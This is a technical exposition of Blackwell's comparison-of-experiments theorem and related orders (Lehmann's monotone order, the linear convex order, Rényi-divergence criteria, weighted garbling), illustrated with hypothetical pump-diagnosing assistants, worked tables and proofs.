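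Lämmel and Shikhman use the example to show what happens when noise may also enter before the examination. In 1958 Claude Shannon proposed an order that allows random changes to the state that goes into a channel as well as to the answer that comes out. Swapping faulty and sound pumps on the way in, and the two answers on the way out, turns either assistant into the other, so Shannon's order treats them as equivalent, although recipients don't. Blackwell's equivalence holds only if the noise is confined to the answers.

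### One garbling for every recipient

A different proof of the hard direction starts from the fact that if K is worth at least as much as L to everyone, then for each decision problem some garbling of K does at least as well as L. That garbling could vary from problem to problem, so the difficulty is to show that a single one works for all of them.

Börgers, following a 1954 book by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, uses a two-player game to get from many garblings to one. The first player chooses a table of losses between 0 and 1, with one loss for each combination of a state and an answer of L. The second player chooses a garbling M of K. The second then pays the first the total expected loss from acting on KM minus the total expected loss from acting on L.

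If the second player could see the losses before choosing, they would never have to pay more than zero, because by assumption some garbling of K does at least as well as L on those losses. Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria implies that they can do equally well without seeing the losses, so a single table M₀ keeps the payment at zero or less whatever losses the first player chooses. If some answer were more likely in some state under KM₀ than under L, the first player could set a loss of 1 for that combination and 0 for all the others, and collect a positive payment. So no entry of KM₀ is larger than the corresponding entry of L. Since every row of both tables sums to 1, the tables are equal.

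When the sources are A and B, the second player has no such table. The first player can set a loss of 1 for replacing a sound pump and 0.25 for leaving a faulty one. Acting on B then gives a loss of 0.125, while acting on any garbling of A gives at least 0.25. These are the losses of the owner with t = 0.8, on a different scale.

### From two states to the general case

Blackwell's 1951 paper already proved the easy direction for any finite number of states. The proof used posteriors and convex functions, as above, and Blackwell credited the inequality for convex functions to Hodges and Lehmann and to Doob. The paper proved the hard direction only for two states.

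The two-state proof builds the mean-preserving spread step by step. For each threshold t, Blackwell considered the average amount by which the posterior falls short of t, counting zero when it doesn't. Plotting this average against t gives a curve for each channel. If nobody prefers L, K's curve never lies below L's. Blackwell drew a tangent to the upper curve and found the two points, a and b, where it meets the lower one. He then took every posterior of L that lies between a and b and split it between those two points, keeping its mean. This raises the lower curve to touch the upper one without crossing it. By repeating the step at points all along the curve, he turned L's distribution of posteriors into K's in the limit.

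Getting from C to A takes only one step. The middle of A's curve is straight, and the tangent there meets C's curve at 0.2 and 0.8. Scattering C's posteriors to those two values gives A's distribution.

The method relies on a belief being a single number, as it is with two states. With three, a belief is a point in a triangle, and a tangent line no longer determines two end points. Blackwell wrote that the extension to several dimensions would give the general theorem, and that this extension remained unsolved. He also reported S. Sherman's remark that the two-state results, for finitely many outcomes, were already in print in a "somewhat disguised" form.

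Charles Stein wrote notes on the comparison of experiments (cited by Tamuz) at the University of Chicago in 1951, and by 1953 Sherman, Stein and Blackwell had settled the general case. Some writers therefore name the result after all three, including van Rooyen (2025), whose *On Experiments* gives a streamlined proof.

Economists have kept looking for shorter proofs. *A simple proof of Blackwell's Comparison of experiments theorem* appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1982, and later papers offer an elementary proof and a proof by diagrams. QuantEcon follows Kihlstrom's 1984 treatment, which recasts the theorem in Bayesian terms, as a comparison of distributions of posteriors. Liang's proof is based on the proof by diagrams in Henrique de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018), which treats channels, garblings and decision rules as the same kind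 of object, a map from inputs to probabilities of outputs. Composing these maps shows in a few lines that garbling and attainable behaviour are equivalent, and the proof needs the separating hyperplane only once, to find the witness. The hyperplane argument shows that a garbling table exists but, unlike the tangent construction of 1951, does not build one.

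## Testing a pair of channels, and why most pairs cannot be ranked

Blackwell's theorem reduces a claim about every recipient to the existence of one table of noise, but comparing two channels still requires finding that table or showing that none exists. When the channels are finite, a finite calculation can always do this, and with two states it takes only a few comparisons.

### Two states

With two states, we can compare channels K and L for every recipient, including the insurer who states a probability, by checking only the owners who either replace a pump or leave it running. A recipient's best expected payoff is a convex function of their belief, which here is a single number. We can approximate any such function as closely as we like by adding a straight line to a weighted sum, with positive weights, of functions that are zero up to some threshold t and rise steadily after it. These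 are the payoff functions of pump owners. The straight line adds the same amount to the value of both channels, because each channel's posteriors average to the prior. So K dominates L exactly if K is worth at least as much as L at every threshold t, and we can check this with any single prior that rules out neither state.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, uses this test to compare the beliefs that different systems lead people to hold. If one system is more useful than another at some treatment thresholds and less useful at others, neither is more informative, and the better choice depends on the threshold.

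Blackwell stated the test in 1951 in terms of areas. Let F(x) be the probability that the posterior is at most x. For A, F is 0 below 0.2, 1/2 between 0.2 and 0.8, and 1 from 0.8 upwards. The area under F from 0 to t is the height at t of the curve in his two-state proof, so K dominates L exactly if K's area is never smaller than L's. With even odds, a channel's value to an owner is the same as this area for t up to 0.5, and the area minus (t − 0.5) for higher t. For A and B:

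| Threshold t | Area for A | Area for B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.025 |

A is worth more than B at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, and B is worth more above 0.6. Below 0.2 neither is worth anything. An owner with a low threshold replaces the pump by default, so an answer is useful only if it convinces them that the pump is sound, and A's "sound" is stronger evidence of that than B's. An owner with a high threshold leaves the pump alone unless convinced that it is faulty, and B's "faulty" is the stronger evidence. A would rank above B if the ranking only had to hold for owners with thresholds below 0.6.

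To test whether K dominates L, it is enough to compare their areas at K's posteriors rather than at every t. Between two neighbouring posteriors of K, K's area grows along a straight line and L's follows a convex curve, so if L's area isn't larger at either end, it can't be larger in between. A's posteriors are 0.2, where the areas are equal, and 0.8, where B's is larger, so A does not dominate B. B does not dominate A either, because at 1/3 B's area is 0 and A's is about 0.07.

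### Two answers each

If both channels have only two answers, we can test them more quickly by comparing their posteriors. Blackwell showed that K dominates L exactly if K's lower posterior is no higher than L's and K's upper posterior is no lower than L's. We can ignore how often each posterior occurs, because the prior and the two posteriors determine those frequencies.

With even odds, A's bracket runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and contains C's, which runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so A dominates C. B's bracket runs from 1/3 to 1. Neither A's bracket nor B's contains the other, so A and B are incomparable.

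Blackwell used the rule to solve a sampling problem, which can be restated with pumps. Suppose that 10% of all pumps carry salt water and 30% leak. Either the two traits are unrelated and 3% of pumps have both, or salt water promotes leaks and 6% have both. An inspector who considers these possibilities equally likely can draw one pump at random from any of four groups (pumps that carry salt water, pumps that don't, pumps that leak and pumps that don't) and check it for the other trait.

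| Group the inspector draws from | Lower posterior that salt water promotes leaks | Upper posterior |
|---|---|---|
| pumps that carry salt water | 0.36 (the pump is dry) | 0.67 (it leaks) |
| pumps that leak | 0.47 (it carries fresh water) | 0.67 (it carries salt water) |
| pumps that don't leak | 0.36 (it carries salt water) | 0.51 (it carries fresh water) |
| pumps that carry fresh water | 0.47 (it leaks) | 0.51 (it is dry) |

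The numbers repeat because a leaking salt-water pump is twice as probable if the traits are related, whichever group it was drawn from. The bracket for salt-water pumps contains the other three, so drawing from that group is best whatever the inspector wants to do with the result. Drawing from the fresh-water pumps is worst. The other two options cannot be ranked against each other. Blackwell showed that drawing from the rarest of the four groups is always best, and that with several draws it is best to take all of them from that group, even if the inspector could choose each group after seeing the previous pumps.

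The bracket rule still works if L has more than two answers, but it can fail if K has more than two. Suppose Assistant D says "can't tell" about half of all pumps, whatever their condition, and is right about 95% of the others. Its posteriors are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, which bracket A's. But to the owner with t = 0.5, D is worth only 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11, while A is worth 0.15. D does better at t = 0.9, where A is worth nothing, so the two are incomparable.

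Kim and Obara (2024), in *Weighted Garbling*, study the more permissive order that compares only the extreme posteriors, which would rank D above A. They show that the higher-ranked source is worth at least some fixed fraction of the other to every recipient. By their formula, D is worth at least three quarters as much as A.

### More than two states

With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and QuantEcon notes that the threshold test, which uses payoffs of the form max(p − t, 0), does not extend to this case. A direct search for the garbling table M always works.

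Finding M is a *linear program*, because the unknowns are the entries of M and every condition that makes M a garbling table is linear in them. Standard software can solve a linear program exactly or prove that it has no solution. A proof that there is no solution consists of a set of coefficients that can serve as a witness's payoffs. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) shows that a witness also exists when the channels have infinitely many answers.

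QuantEcon searches numerically for the M that brings KM as close as possible to L. For the assistant that can say "unsure" and the version that tosses a coin instead, the distance is about 0.000000005 in one direction and 0.144 in the other. Because of rounding, the distance is never exactly zero, so the user has to choose a tolerance. QuantEcon uses one in a million.

If K has as many answers as there are states, and its table has an inverse, no search is necessary. The only candidate for M is K⁻¹L, whose rows always sum to 1, so K dominates L exactly if K⁻¹L has no negative entry. For A and B,

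$$A^{-1}B = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ -1/6 & 7/6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each table has a negative entry, which confirms that neither assistant dominates the other.

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives the geometric version of this test. With three states and three answers, K's posteriors are the corners of a triangle, and K dominates L exactly if all of L's posteriors lie inside it. This condition extends the bracket rule to more dimensions. The weights that express one of L's posteriors as an average of the corners also determine the noise that produces the corresponding answer. Kim and Obara credit a similar result to Wu (2023).

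Checking only recipients who have two options is sufficient with two states but not with three. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) shows this with an example, which I restate here for pumps. Suppose a broken pump has a bad bearing, a bad seal or a bad motor, each with probability 1/3. One assistant names the fault half the time and otherwise says "can't tell". Another always names one of the two parts that are fine, picking between them at random. To a recipient with two options, the first assistant is always worth at least as much as the second, yet it does not rank above the second in Blackwell's order.

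Now consider a mechanic who carries one spare of each part and has to send one back. Sending back a spare that the repair doesn't need gains 1, and sending back the one it does need costs 5. With the assistant that names a good part, the mechanic always gains 1. With the other, they gain 1 half the time and have to guess the rest of the time, for an average of −1, so they expect 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2 for this case, which seems to be a slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

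### What "most pairs" means

Many writers remark that few pairs can be ranked. Kosenko (2021), in *Algebraic Properties of Blackwell’s Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness*, writes that "most" experiments are not ranked, but puts the word in quotation marks and adds "loosely speaking". Kim and Obara say that many experiments are not comparable. A literal claim about "most" pairs requires a way of drawing pairs at random, which these writers don't specify. The calculation below is original to this report, and its results vary greatly with the number of states and answers.

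The simplest case has two states and two answers. Let x be the share of faulty pumps for which a channel answers "faulty" and y the share of sound pumps for which it does, with both drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The two-answer channels that (x, y) dominates fill the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (x, y), (1, 1) and (1 − x, 1 − y). Its area, |x − y|, is the probability that (x, y) dominates another channel drawn in the same way. The average of |x − y| is 1/3, so each channel in a random pair has a 1/3 chance of dominating the other. The probability that both dominate each other is zero, so **two thirds of these pairs can be ranked**, and the claim that most pairs cannot be ranked is false in this case.

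The proportion of random channels that are incomparable with a given channel varies. A dominates 60% of random channels and 10% dominate A, so the other 30% are incomparable with it. B dominates 50%. Almost none dominate B, because a channel that does must have an answer it never gives about sound pumps. B is therefore incomparable with the other half.

Random channels include many poor ones, which are easy to beat. Assistants that compete for the same customers are likely to be about equally good, and this makes ranking them harder. On an even mix of pumps, an assistant with x above y is right with probability (1 + x − y)/2, so its accuracy fixes the area of its parallelogram. A parallelogram can't contain a different one of the same area. Two assistants with the same accuracy on an even mix are therefore incomparable unless their tables are identical. If the accuracies differ, only the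 more accurate assistant can dominate. Among assistants that are right 65% of the time on an even mix, A dominates about 71%, and among those that are right 79% of the time, it dominates only 8%. (Here x is drawn uniformly from the values possible at that accuracy.)

With more than two states, suppose K has as many answers as there are states. If L has m answers and each of its rows is drawn uniformly, K dominates L with probability |det K|^(m−1), because multiplying every possible noise table M by K shrinks the space of tables by that factor. For two states, det K is x − y. With three states and three answers each, the probability averages 1/72 over random K. Counting both directions, 1 pair in 36 can be ranked, or just under 3%. Even a fairly good channel dominates few others. A three-state example from QuantEcon gives the correct answer 70% of the time in every state, but its determinant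 is 0.31, so it dominates fewer than 10% of random channels with three answers.

| States | Answers per channel | Share of random pairs that can be ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/36 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Pairs of the kind in the last row can sometimes be ranked, but the pairs that can be have probability zero, just as a dart has probability zero of landing exactly on a given line. This is because every column of KM is a weighted sum of K's columns. If K has two answers and there are three states, these sums all lie in a plane, and a randomly drawn column of L almost never does. In general, if K has fewer answers than there are states, it dominates almost no channel with two or more answers. If both channels have at least two answers but fewer than there are states, almost every pair is incomparable.

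M has to turn K into L, and its entries have to be probabilities. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies a weaker order that allows negative entries. Its highest-ranked channels are those that would let someone work out the proportion of the population in each state from the frequencies of the answers. A, B and C all do this for pumps, so the weaker order ranks them equally. Negative entries are therefore the only obstacle to ranking A and B, but when a channel has too few answers, there is usually no matrix that turns it into the other channel.

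### A ranking that a small error destroys

Blackwell ended his 1951 paper with an example of this second obstacle. Suppose a pump can be sound, worn or faulty, each with probability 1/3. An alarm never rings for sound pumps, rings for half of worn ones, and always rings for faulty ones. In Blackwell's notation this is the channel (0, 1/2, 1). The alarm separates sound pumps from faulty ones perfectly, but the only two-answer channels it dominates are those whose probability of ringing for a worn pump is exactly halfway between their probabilities for a sound and a faulty one.

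Blackwell's alarm dominates a weak alarm that rings for 49% of sound pumps, 50% of worn ones and 51% of faulty ones. It does not dominate a second alarm that is the same except that it rings for 52% of faulty pumps, even though this second alarm is nearly useless.

Blackwell's alarm provides no information about whether a pump is worn, because the probability of wear is 1/3 whether or not it rings. The feeble 52% alarm moves that probability slightly, to 0.331 or 0.336. A recipient who gains 1 by acting on a sound or faulty pump and loses 2 by acting on a worn one can't profit from Blackwell's alarm, but expects to gain 0.0033 from the feeble one. Blackwell pointed out that an arbitrarily small change is enough to destroy any of the rankings in this example, and took this as a sign that the order is "quite strong" when there are more than two states.

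This matters when the tables are estimated from data. With a record of 1,000 worn pumps, the estimated share for which the alarm rings is typically off by one or two percentage points. Even if one alarm really dominated another, the two would almost certainly look incomparable in the estimated tables.

The ranking of A over C is much sturdier, because a gap of 0.15 separates the ends of their brackets. The same is true of QuantEcon's three-state example and its garbling, since the smallest entry of the noise table is 0.05 and small errors in either channel would leave all the entries positive. Rankings with two states can also be fragile if they hold with no margin. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019), by Xiaosheng Mu and three co-authors, gives an example in which one source reports a number between 0 and 1 and the other gives one of two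 answers, with probabilities that depend on a parameter p. At p = 0.625, rounding the number to 0 or 1 reproduces the second source exactly, so the first source dominates. At p = 0.63, neither dominates.

### Asking more than once

Repetition can make an incomparable pair comparable. Blackwell had shown that if K dominates L, then two independent answers from K dominate two from L. He asked whether the converse holds, and it does not. Mu and colleagues describe pairs that are incomparable when the recipient hears one answer from each source, but in which one source dominates if the recipient hears enough independent answers. If we keep doubling the number of answers from such a pair, dominance must first appear at some doubling. The two bundles of answers just before that doubling are a counterexample to the converse, because they are incomparable even though two independent copies of one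 dominate two of the other.

Mu and colleagues' criterion for two states uses Rényi divergences, which measure how much a source's answers differ between the two states. By this criterion, enough answers from D dominate the same number from A. D's "can't tell" answers matter less the more times it examines the same pump, provided that its examinations are independent.

A and B cannot be ranked, no matter how many times each is asked. However many times A says "faulty", the probability of a fault stays below 1, so an owner whose threshold is close enough to 1 still prefers B. But if each assistant says "sound" n times, the odds of a fault fall to 1 in 4ⁿ with A and only to 1 in 2ⁿ with B, so owners with very low thresholds prefer A.

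With three or more states, no one has a simple criterion for which pairs become comparable. Mu and colleagues conjectured one, and Liu's paper, a preprint of September 2026, offers a counterexample with three states and two answers:

| State | Chance of the first answer from P | Chance of the first answer from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 11/15 |

The pair satisfies all the conditions of the conjecture, yet P does not dominate Q for any number of answers. Each sequence of n answers gives a point whose coordinates are the likelihood ratios of state 1 to state 0 and of state 2 to state 0. For P, the two ratios always multiply to (16/25)ⁿ, so its points all lie on one hyperbola. If n answers from Q were a garbling of n answers from P, each of Q's points would be an average of P's points. An average of different points on the hyperbola lies strictly above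 it. But when Q gives its second answer n times in a row, the point lies on the hyperbola, so it would have to coincide with one of P's points. That would require 3ⁿ to be a power of 4, which is impossible.

### The nearest channels above and below

Suppose neither of two channels, A and B, dominates the other, and a company wants to replace both with a single assistant without making any customer worse off. The new channel has to dominate both A and B. Ideally, one such channel would be dominated by all the others. This least informative replacement is called the *least upper bound*.

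With two states there always is one. de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, building on Bertschinger and Rauh, obtain it by drawing the two parallelograms of attainable behaviour and taking the smallest convex shape that contains both. For A and B, the lower edge of this shape runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), then to (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 1). Each segment gives one answer of the new channel:

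| State of the pump | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| sound | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior probability of a fault | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Merging the first two answers gives A, and merging the last two gives B. At every threshold, the channel is worth as much as the better of A and B. The posterior of 0.6 is also the threshold at which the better of the two changes.

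An owner may be able to consult both assistants without knowing how their errors are related. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two states, the payoff this owner can guarantee is the expected payoff from the least upper bound. For A and B, the worst case is that B says "faulty" only about pumps that A also calls "faulty", so the possible pairs of answers are the three columns above. An owner who only has to decide whether to replace a pump therefore can't guarantee more than they would get from the better assistant for their threshold alone. Recipients with more options can gain from listening to both. The insurer who states a probability would get 0.11 from the least upper bound, compared with 0.09 from A and about 0.083 from B.

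A and B also have a *greatest lower bound*, the most informative channel that both dominate. It corresponds to the area where the two parallelograms overlap. Its posteriors are 1/3 and 0.8, the ends of the overlap between A's and B's brackets, and it returns "faulty" for 4/7 of faulty pumps and 1/7 of sound ones. Anyone who has either assistant can reproduce this channel's answers. An order in which every pair has both bounds is called a *lattice*.

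With three or more states, Blackwell's order is not a lattice. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this with two channels that give one of three answers, X, Y or Z:

| State | First channel: X, Y, Z | Second channel: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

For recipients with two actions, the attainable behaviour of each channel is now a solid inside a cube. Every face of such a solid is symmetric about the face's own centre. The region where the two solids overlap has triangular faces, which lack this symmetry, so it is not the attainable behaviour of any channel. Each point in the region corresponds to a two-answer channel that both original channels dominate. A greatest lower bound would have to dominate all of these two-answer channels and be dominated by both originals, so its solid would have to be exactly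 this region, which is impossible. The same argument, applied to the two-answer channels at the corners of the region, shows that a finite collection of channels need not have a least upper bound.

So with two states, the same worst case applies to every recipient who has several sources and doesn't know how their errors are related. With three or more states, de Oliveira and colleagues point out, the worst case generally depends on the decision the recipient faces.

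## Rankings for narrower groups of recipients

An adviser who knows something about the recipients can rule out some witnesses and so rank more pairs. For example, A and B can be ranked when no owner has a threshold above 0.6. Advisers seldom know thresholds, but they may know that the recipients' choices have a natural order, that the recipients have only two options, or that the recipients will ask many times.

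### When higher actions suit higher states

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, thought that requiring one source to be better for all decision problems was too demanding. His example was a measurement whose error is equally likely to fall anywhere in some interval. A shorter interval should mean a better measurement, but Blackwell's order can leave two such measurements unranked. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, call this failure surprising.

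The same thing happens with whole numbers. Suppose a pump has 0, 1, 2 or 3 worn bearings, all equally likely. A fine gauge shows the true number or one more, with even odds. A coarse gauge shows the true number, one more or two more, each with probability 1/3. Almost anyone would choose the fine gauge, but the coarse gauge is better for a recipient who may bet that the number is even, winning 1 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. With the fine gauge, this recipient profits only from a reading of 0, which comes up an eighth of the time and proves that no bearing is worn. Readings of 1, 2 and 3 leave an even and an odd number equally likely, and a reading of 4 proves that the number is 3. The fine gauge is therefore worth 1/8. With the coarse gauge, the recipient also profits from a reading of 2, which leaves 0, 1 and 2 equally likely and so makes an even number twice as likely as an odd one.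 The coarse gauge is worth 1/6.

Anyone with the fine gauge can, however, reproduce an even coarser gauge, with errors of 0, 1, 2 or 3, by tossing a coin and adding 0 or 2 to the reading. With Lehmann's continuous errors, if the unknown quantity can be any real number, adding noise can turn the short interval into the long one only if the long one's length is a whole-number multiple of the short one's.

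Lehmann proposed comparing channels only in *monotone* problems, where the states and actions each have an order and higher actions suit higher states. Choosing how many bearings to replace is such a problem, but betting on an even number isn't, because the bet alternates between good and bad as the number rises. The answers must have an order too, and the higher of any two answers must become more probable relative to the lower as the state rises. This is the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, and both gauges have it. One channel ranks above another in Lehmann's order if it is worth at least as much in every monotone problem. The fine gauge ranks above the coarse one. For example, to a recipient who gains 1 by overhauling a pump with two or three worn bearings and loses 1 by overhauling any other, the fine gauge is worth 0.375 and the coarse one 0.333.

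Kim (2023) gives another description of Lehmann's order, in terms of noise, which *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) uses as its definition. Blackwell's order requires the noise to be the same in every state, while Lehmann's lets it depend on the state, as long as it is more likely to produce high answers in low states. Formally, each state i has a garbling table M(i), and for any original answer, the probability that M(i) turns it into an answer no higher than a given level never falls as i rises.

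A reading of 2 on the fine gauge means that one or two bearings are worn. Suppose we raise this reading to 3 with probability 1/3 if two are worn, or 2/3 if only one is, and otherwise leave it at 2. Treating every reading in this way gives exactly the coarse gauge's probabilities. This requires knowing how many bearings are worn, so a recipient with the fine gauge can't simulate the coarse one. But the noise raises readings more when fewer bearings are worn, so it can only weaken the link between high readings and high states, and only that link matters in a monotone problem.

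The order also ranks Blackwell's alarm for sound, worn and faulty pumps, which rings with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, above the feeble alarm, which rings with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. Blackwell's own order does not rank them. Di Tillio and colleagues give a test for whether a two-answer channel with three ordered states dominates another channel. If the two-answer channel has the monotone likelihood ratio property, it is enough to compare neighbouring states. For each neighbouring pair, the likelihood ratios of the other channel's answers must lie between those of the two-answer channel's answers. For Blackwell's alarm to dominate one that rings with probabilities x ≤ y ≤ z, y must therefore be between z/2 and (1 + x)/2. For the feeble alarm these bounds are 0.26 and 0.745, and y is 0.50, so small errors in the estimated tables no longer matter.

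To use this kind of ranking, the adviser must know how the recipients order the states. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a firm whose profits depend on the next parliament. The firm does best under a centrist parliament, second best under a right-dominated one, and worst under a left-dominated one. An opinion poll measures how far left or right voters lean, so its answers don't follow the firm's order. They show that a two-answer channel without the monotone likelihood ratio property in the recipients' order must pass Blackwell's full test to dominate another channel.

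With two states, Lehmann's order is the same as Blackwell's, so A and B remain unranked. Every pump owner is better off replacing a faulty pump and leaving a sound one in place, so every owner already has a monotone problem. Ranking one source above another whenever all these owners do at least as well with it gives the whole of Blackwell's order.

Unlike Lehmann's order, Blackwell's can be described in two matching ways, by payoffs or by further information that takes a recipient from the lower distribution of posteriors to the higher. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, study which rankings of posterior distributions have both descriptions. Such a ranking must cover any recipient who can choose which of two covered problems to face. Under Bayes' rule, it must also cover people whose payoff doesn't depend on what they do, and whose expected payoff is therefore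 linear in their beliefs. Choices among such payoffs generate all the convex functions, and with them every decision problem. So no ranking strictly weaker than Blackwell's, including Lehmann's, can have both descriptions.

A similar problem arises if recipients can choose between two sources once they know their decision problem. Suppose that, in every decision problem, the better of the two is at least as good as a third source. *Complementary Information Sources* shows that some fixed lottery that picks one of the two sources and reveals which one it picked then Blackwell-dominates the third. If the condition holds for all monotone problems but not for all decision problems, there may be no such lottery that ranks above the third source in Lehmann's order. The paper gives a counterexample with four states and restores the result by requiring the chosen source to serve several monotone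 problems at once.

### Recipients with two options

An adviser may know only that each recipient will say yes or no to something. With two states, this knowledge doesn't change the ranking, because recipients with two options are enough to determine Blackwell's order. With three or more, it leads to the *linear convex order*, which Chen (2025) applies to channels in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*. If each state is assigned a number, the sum of the posterior probabilities weighted by those numbers varies with the answer. K ranks above L if, for every choice of numbers, this sum under K is a mean-preserving spread of the sum under L. If each number is the advantage of "yes" over "no" in that state, the sum is the expected advantage of "yes". Chen proves that K ranks above L exactly when K is worth at least as much as L to every recipient with two options.

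Bertschinger and Rauh's example, the pump with a bad bearing, seal or motor, shows how this works. One assistant names the fault half the time and otherwise says "can't tell", and the other always names one of the two good parts. Suppose "yes" is worth b₁, b₂ or b₃ in the three states and "no" is worth 0, and write x⁺ for the larger of x and 0. The assistant that sometimes names the fault gives an expected payoff of

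$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left[b_1^+ + b_2^+ + b_3^+ + (b_1+b_2+b_3)^+\right],$$

and the one that names a good part gives

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left[(b_1+b_2)^+ + (b_1+b_3)^+ + (b_2+b_3)^+\right].$$

The first expression is never smaller, by Edmund Hlawka's inequality. The linear convex order therefore ranks this pair, which Blackwell's order leaves unranked because of the mechanic who has to send back one of three spares.

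Chen shows that the ranking also holds for recipients with more than two options if the options can be put in an order such that, whatever the recipient believes, the expected payoff rises to a peak along that order and then falls. The mechanic's options can't be ordered this way because, whichever spare is in the middle, a mechanic who is nearly sure that the pump needs that part would rather send back either of the others.

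The linear convex order agrees with Blackwell's when the weaker channel has only two answers, because a witness never needs more actions than that channel has answers. It therefore can't rank the two alarms. It can't rank the two gauges either, because the person who bets on an even number has only two options. Lehmann's order ranks both pairs, since it excludes anyone whose preferred action doesn't rise with the state. Chen shows that, for channels with the monotone likelihood ratio property, Lehmann's order is equivalent to a comparison limited to two-option recipients with monotone problems. K ranks above L in the linear convex order exactly if K passes this comparison for every ordering of the states.

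### Many independent answers

Mu and colleagues credit Stein, Torgersen and Azrieli with the first examples of incomparable channels that repetition makes comparable, though they could not obtain Stein's paper of 1951. A and D, the assistant that says "can't tell" half the time, are such a pair. With even odds, the values are:

| Threshold t | One answer from A | One answer from D | Two answers from A | Two answers from D |
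|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.150 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

Two answers from D are worth more than two from A at each of these thresholds. Both values fall in straight lines from t = 0.5 to t = 0.94, where two answers from A become worthless. D's value is higher at both ends, so it is higher throughout. Thresholds below 0.5 mirror those above, so two answers from D dominate two from A. A and D are therefore a counterexample to the converse that Blackwell asked about in 1951.

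Mu and colleagues' criterion for large numbers of answers uses the Rényi divergence. For a channel K with finitely many answers and a number t > 0 other than 1 (here t is not a decision threshold), this is

$$R_K^{\text{faulty}}(t) = \frac{1}{t-1}\,\log \sum_{j} K(j \mid \text{faulty})^{t}\; K(j \mid \text{sound})^{1-t},$$

and the divergence for "sound" swaps the two states. At t = 1 it is the limit of this expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Small values of t reflect an answer's typical strength as evidence, and large values reflect the strongest evidence the channel can provide. Suppose that no answer from either channel is conclusive, and that the two channels have different highest and different lowest likelihood ratios. Then K dominates L for every sufficiently large number of answers exactly if K has the larger divergence for both states and every t.

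The "only if" part holds because, for each t, the divergence increases with the expected payoff in one particular decision problem, so a channel that dominates another has higher divergences. The divergence of n independent answers is n times that of one, so the comparison is the same for any n. The converse is much harder to prove. For D and A, the divergences are 0.66 and 0.45 at t = 1/2, 1.33 and 0.83 at t = 1, and approach 2.94 and 1.39 as t grows. Azrieli conjectured that checking t = 1/2 is enough for assistants of this type, and Mu and colleagues proved it.

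"Sufficiently large" matters because a ranking that holds for two answers from each source can fail for three. Mu and colleagues mention a case that amounts to comparing an assistant that is right 69.5% of the time with one that says "can't tell" half the time and is otherwise right 80% of the time. Two answers from the assistant that sometimes says "can't tell" dominate two from the other, but three don't dominate three. For an owner with t = 0.5, a second answer from the assistant that always answers adds no value because it can only confirm the first or produce a tie, but a third can break the tie.

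Even a recipient who asks only once may benefit. Under the same conditions on the two channels, Mu and colleagues show that K has the higher divergences if and only if there is some independent source for which K combined with that source dominates L combined with it. Someone with enough other evidence about a pump should therefore prefer D to A whatever decision they face, although someone with no other evidence might not.

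No fixed number of answers can rank A and B, but they become comparable if the number that is enough can differ between recipients. Kim and Obara describe an order of this kind by Moscarini and Smith (2002), which ranks almost every pair. This order ranks B above A. B's only mistake is to miss a fault, and the chance of missing it n times in a row is 1 in 2ⁿ. A's errors shrink more slowly, to about 0.8 of their previous size with each answer. The owner with t = 0.5 prefers B from two answers on. The hospital with t = 0.1 prefers A at four answers (0.029 against 0.022) and B from five on. Owners with thresholds closer to 0 need more answers still, and no number is enough for all of them.

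### A guaranteed share of the value

Kim and Obara's *weighted garbling* requires no knowledge of the recipient but promises less. L is a weighted garbling of K if

$$L(k \mid \text{state}) = \sum_j \gamma_j\, K(j \mid \text{state})\, M(j,k)$$

for some garbling table M and some non-negative weights γ, one for each of K's answers and the same in every state. Ordinary garbling is the case in which every weight is 1. Let β be the smallest value that the largest weight can have. The share of L's value that K guarantees is then exactly 1/β.

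An owner can use coin tosses to see why the share for D and A is three quarters. Suppose the owner randomly discards half of D's "can't tell" answers and replaces each of the rest with "faulty" or "sound" by tossing a coin. The remaining answers cover three quarters of the faulty pumps and three quarters of the sound ones, and they are right 80% of the time, as A's are. (The weights are 4/3 for D's verdicts and 2/3 for "can't tell".) For the owner with t = 0.5, D is worth exactly three quarters as much as A.

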